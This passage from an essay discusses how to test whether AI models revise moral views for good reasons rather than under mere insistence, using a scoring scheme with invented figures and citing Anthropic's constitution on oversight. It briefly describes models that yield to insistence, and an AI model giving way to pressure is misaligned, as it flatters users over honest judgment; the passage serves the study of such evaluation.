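To take invented figures, a model that revised its view 60% of the time after an argument and 55% after insistence would score 0.05, while one that revised it 60% of the time after an argument and 10% after insistence would score 0.50. Bad arguments would make a useful third condition, since a model should resist those too. Olson and Forbus's program would score zero on its moral principles because neither arguments nor insistence would change them. This protects it from trolls but would also prevent it from correcting a bad principle.

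Leibo and colleagues regard standards of reasoning as norms, which people learn and enforce like any others, so they would point out that communities also differ about what counts as a good argument. A researcher can reduce this problem by using arguments that nearly everyone accepts, such as those that correct a factual mistake or expose a contradiction. These arguments will not resolve every moral disagreement, but the researcher can use them to test whether a model's verdicts depend on reasons at all.

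Some developers already give models reasons along with rules. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a constitution for its models that explains most of its guidance and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The constitution acknowledges that the values a model learns in training may be flawed, and gives this as a reason for Claude to put a high priority on not undermining human oversight. Oversight can correct flaws that people recognise, but it helps much less when the model has learned a moral mistake from its overseers.
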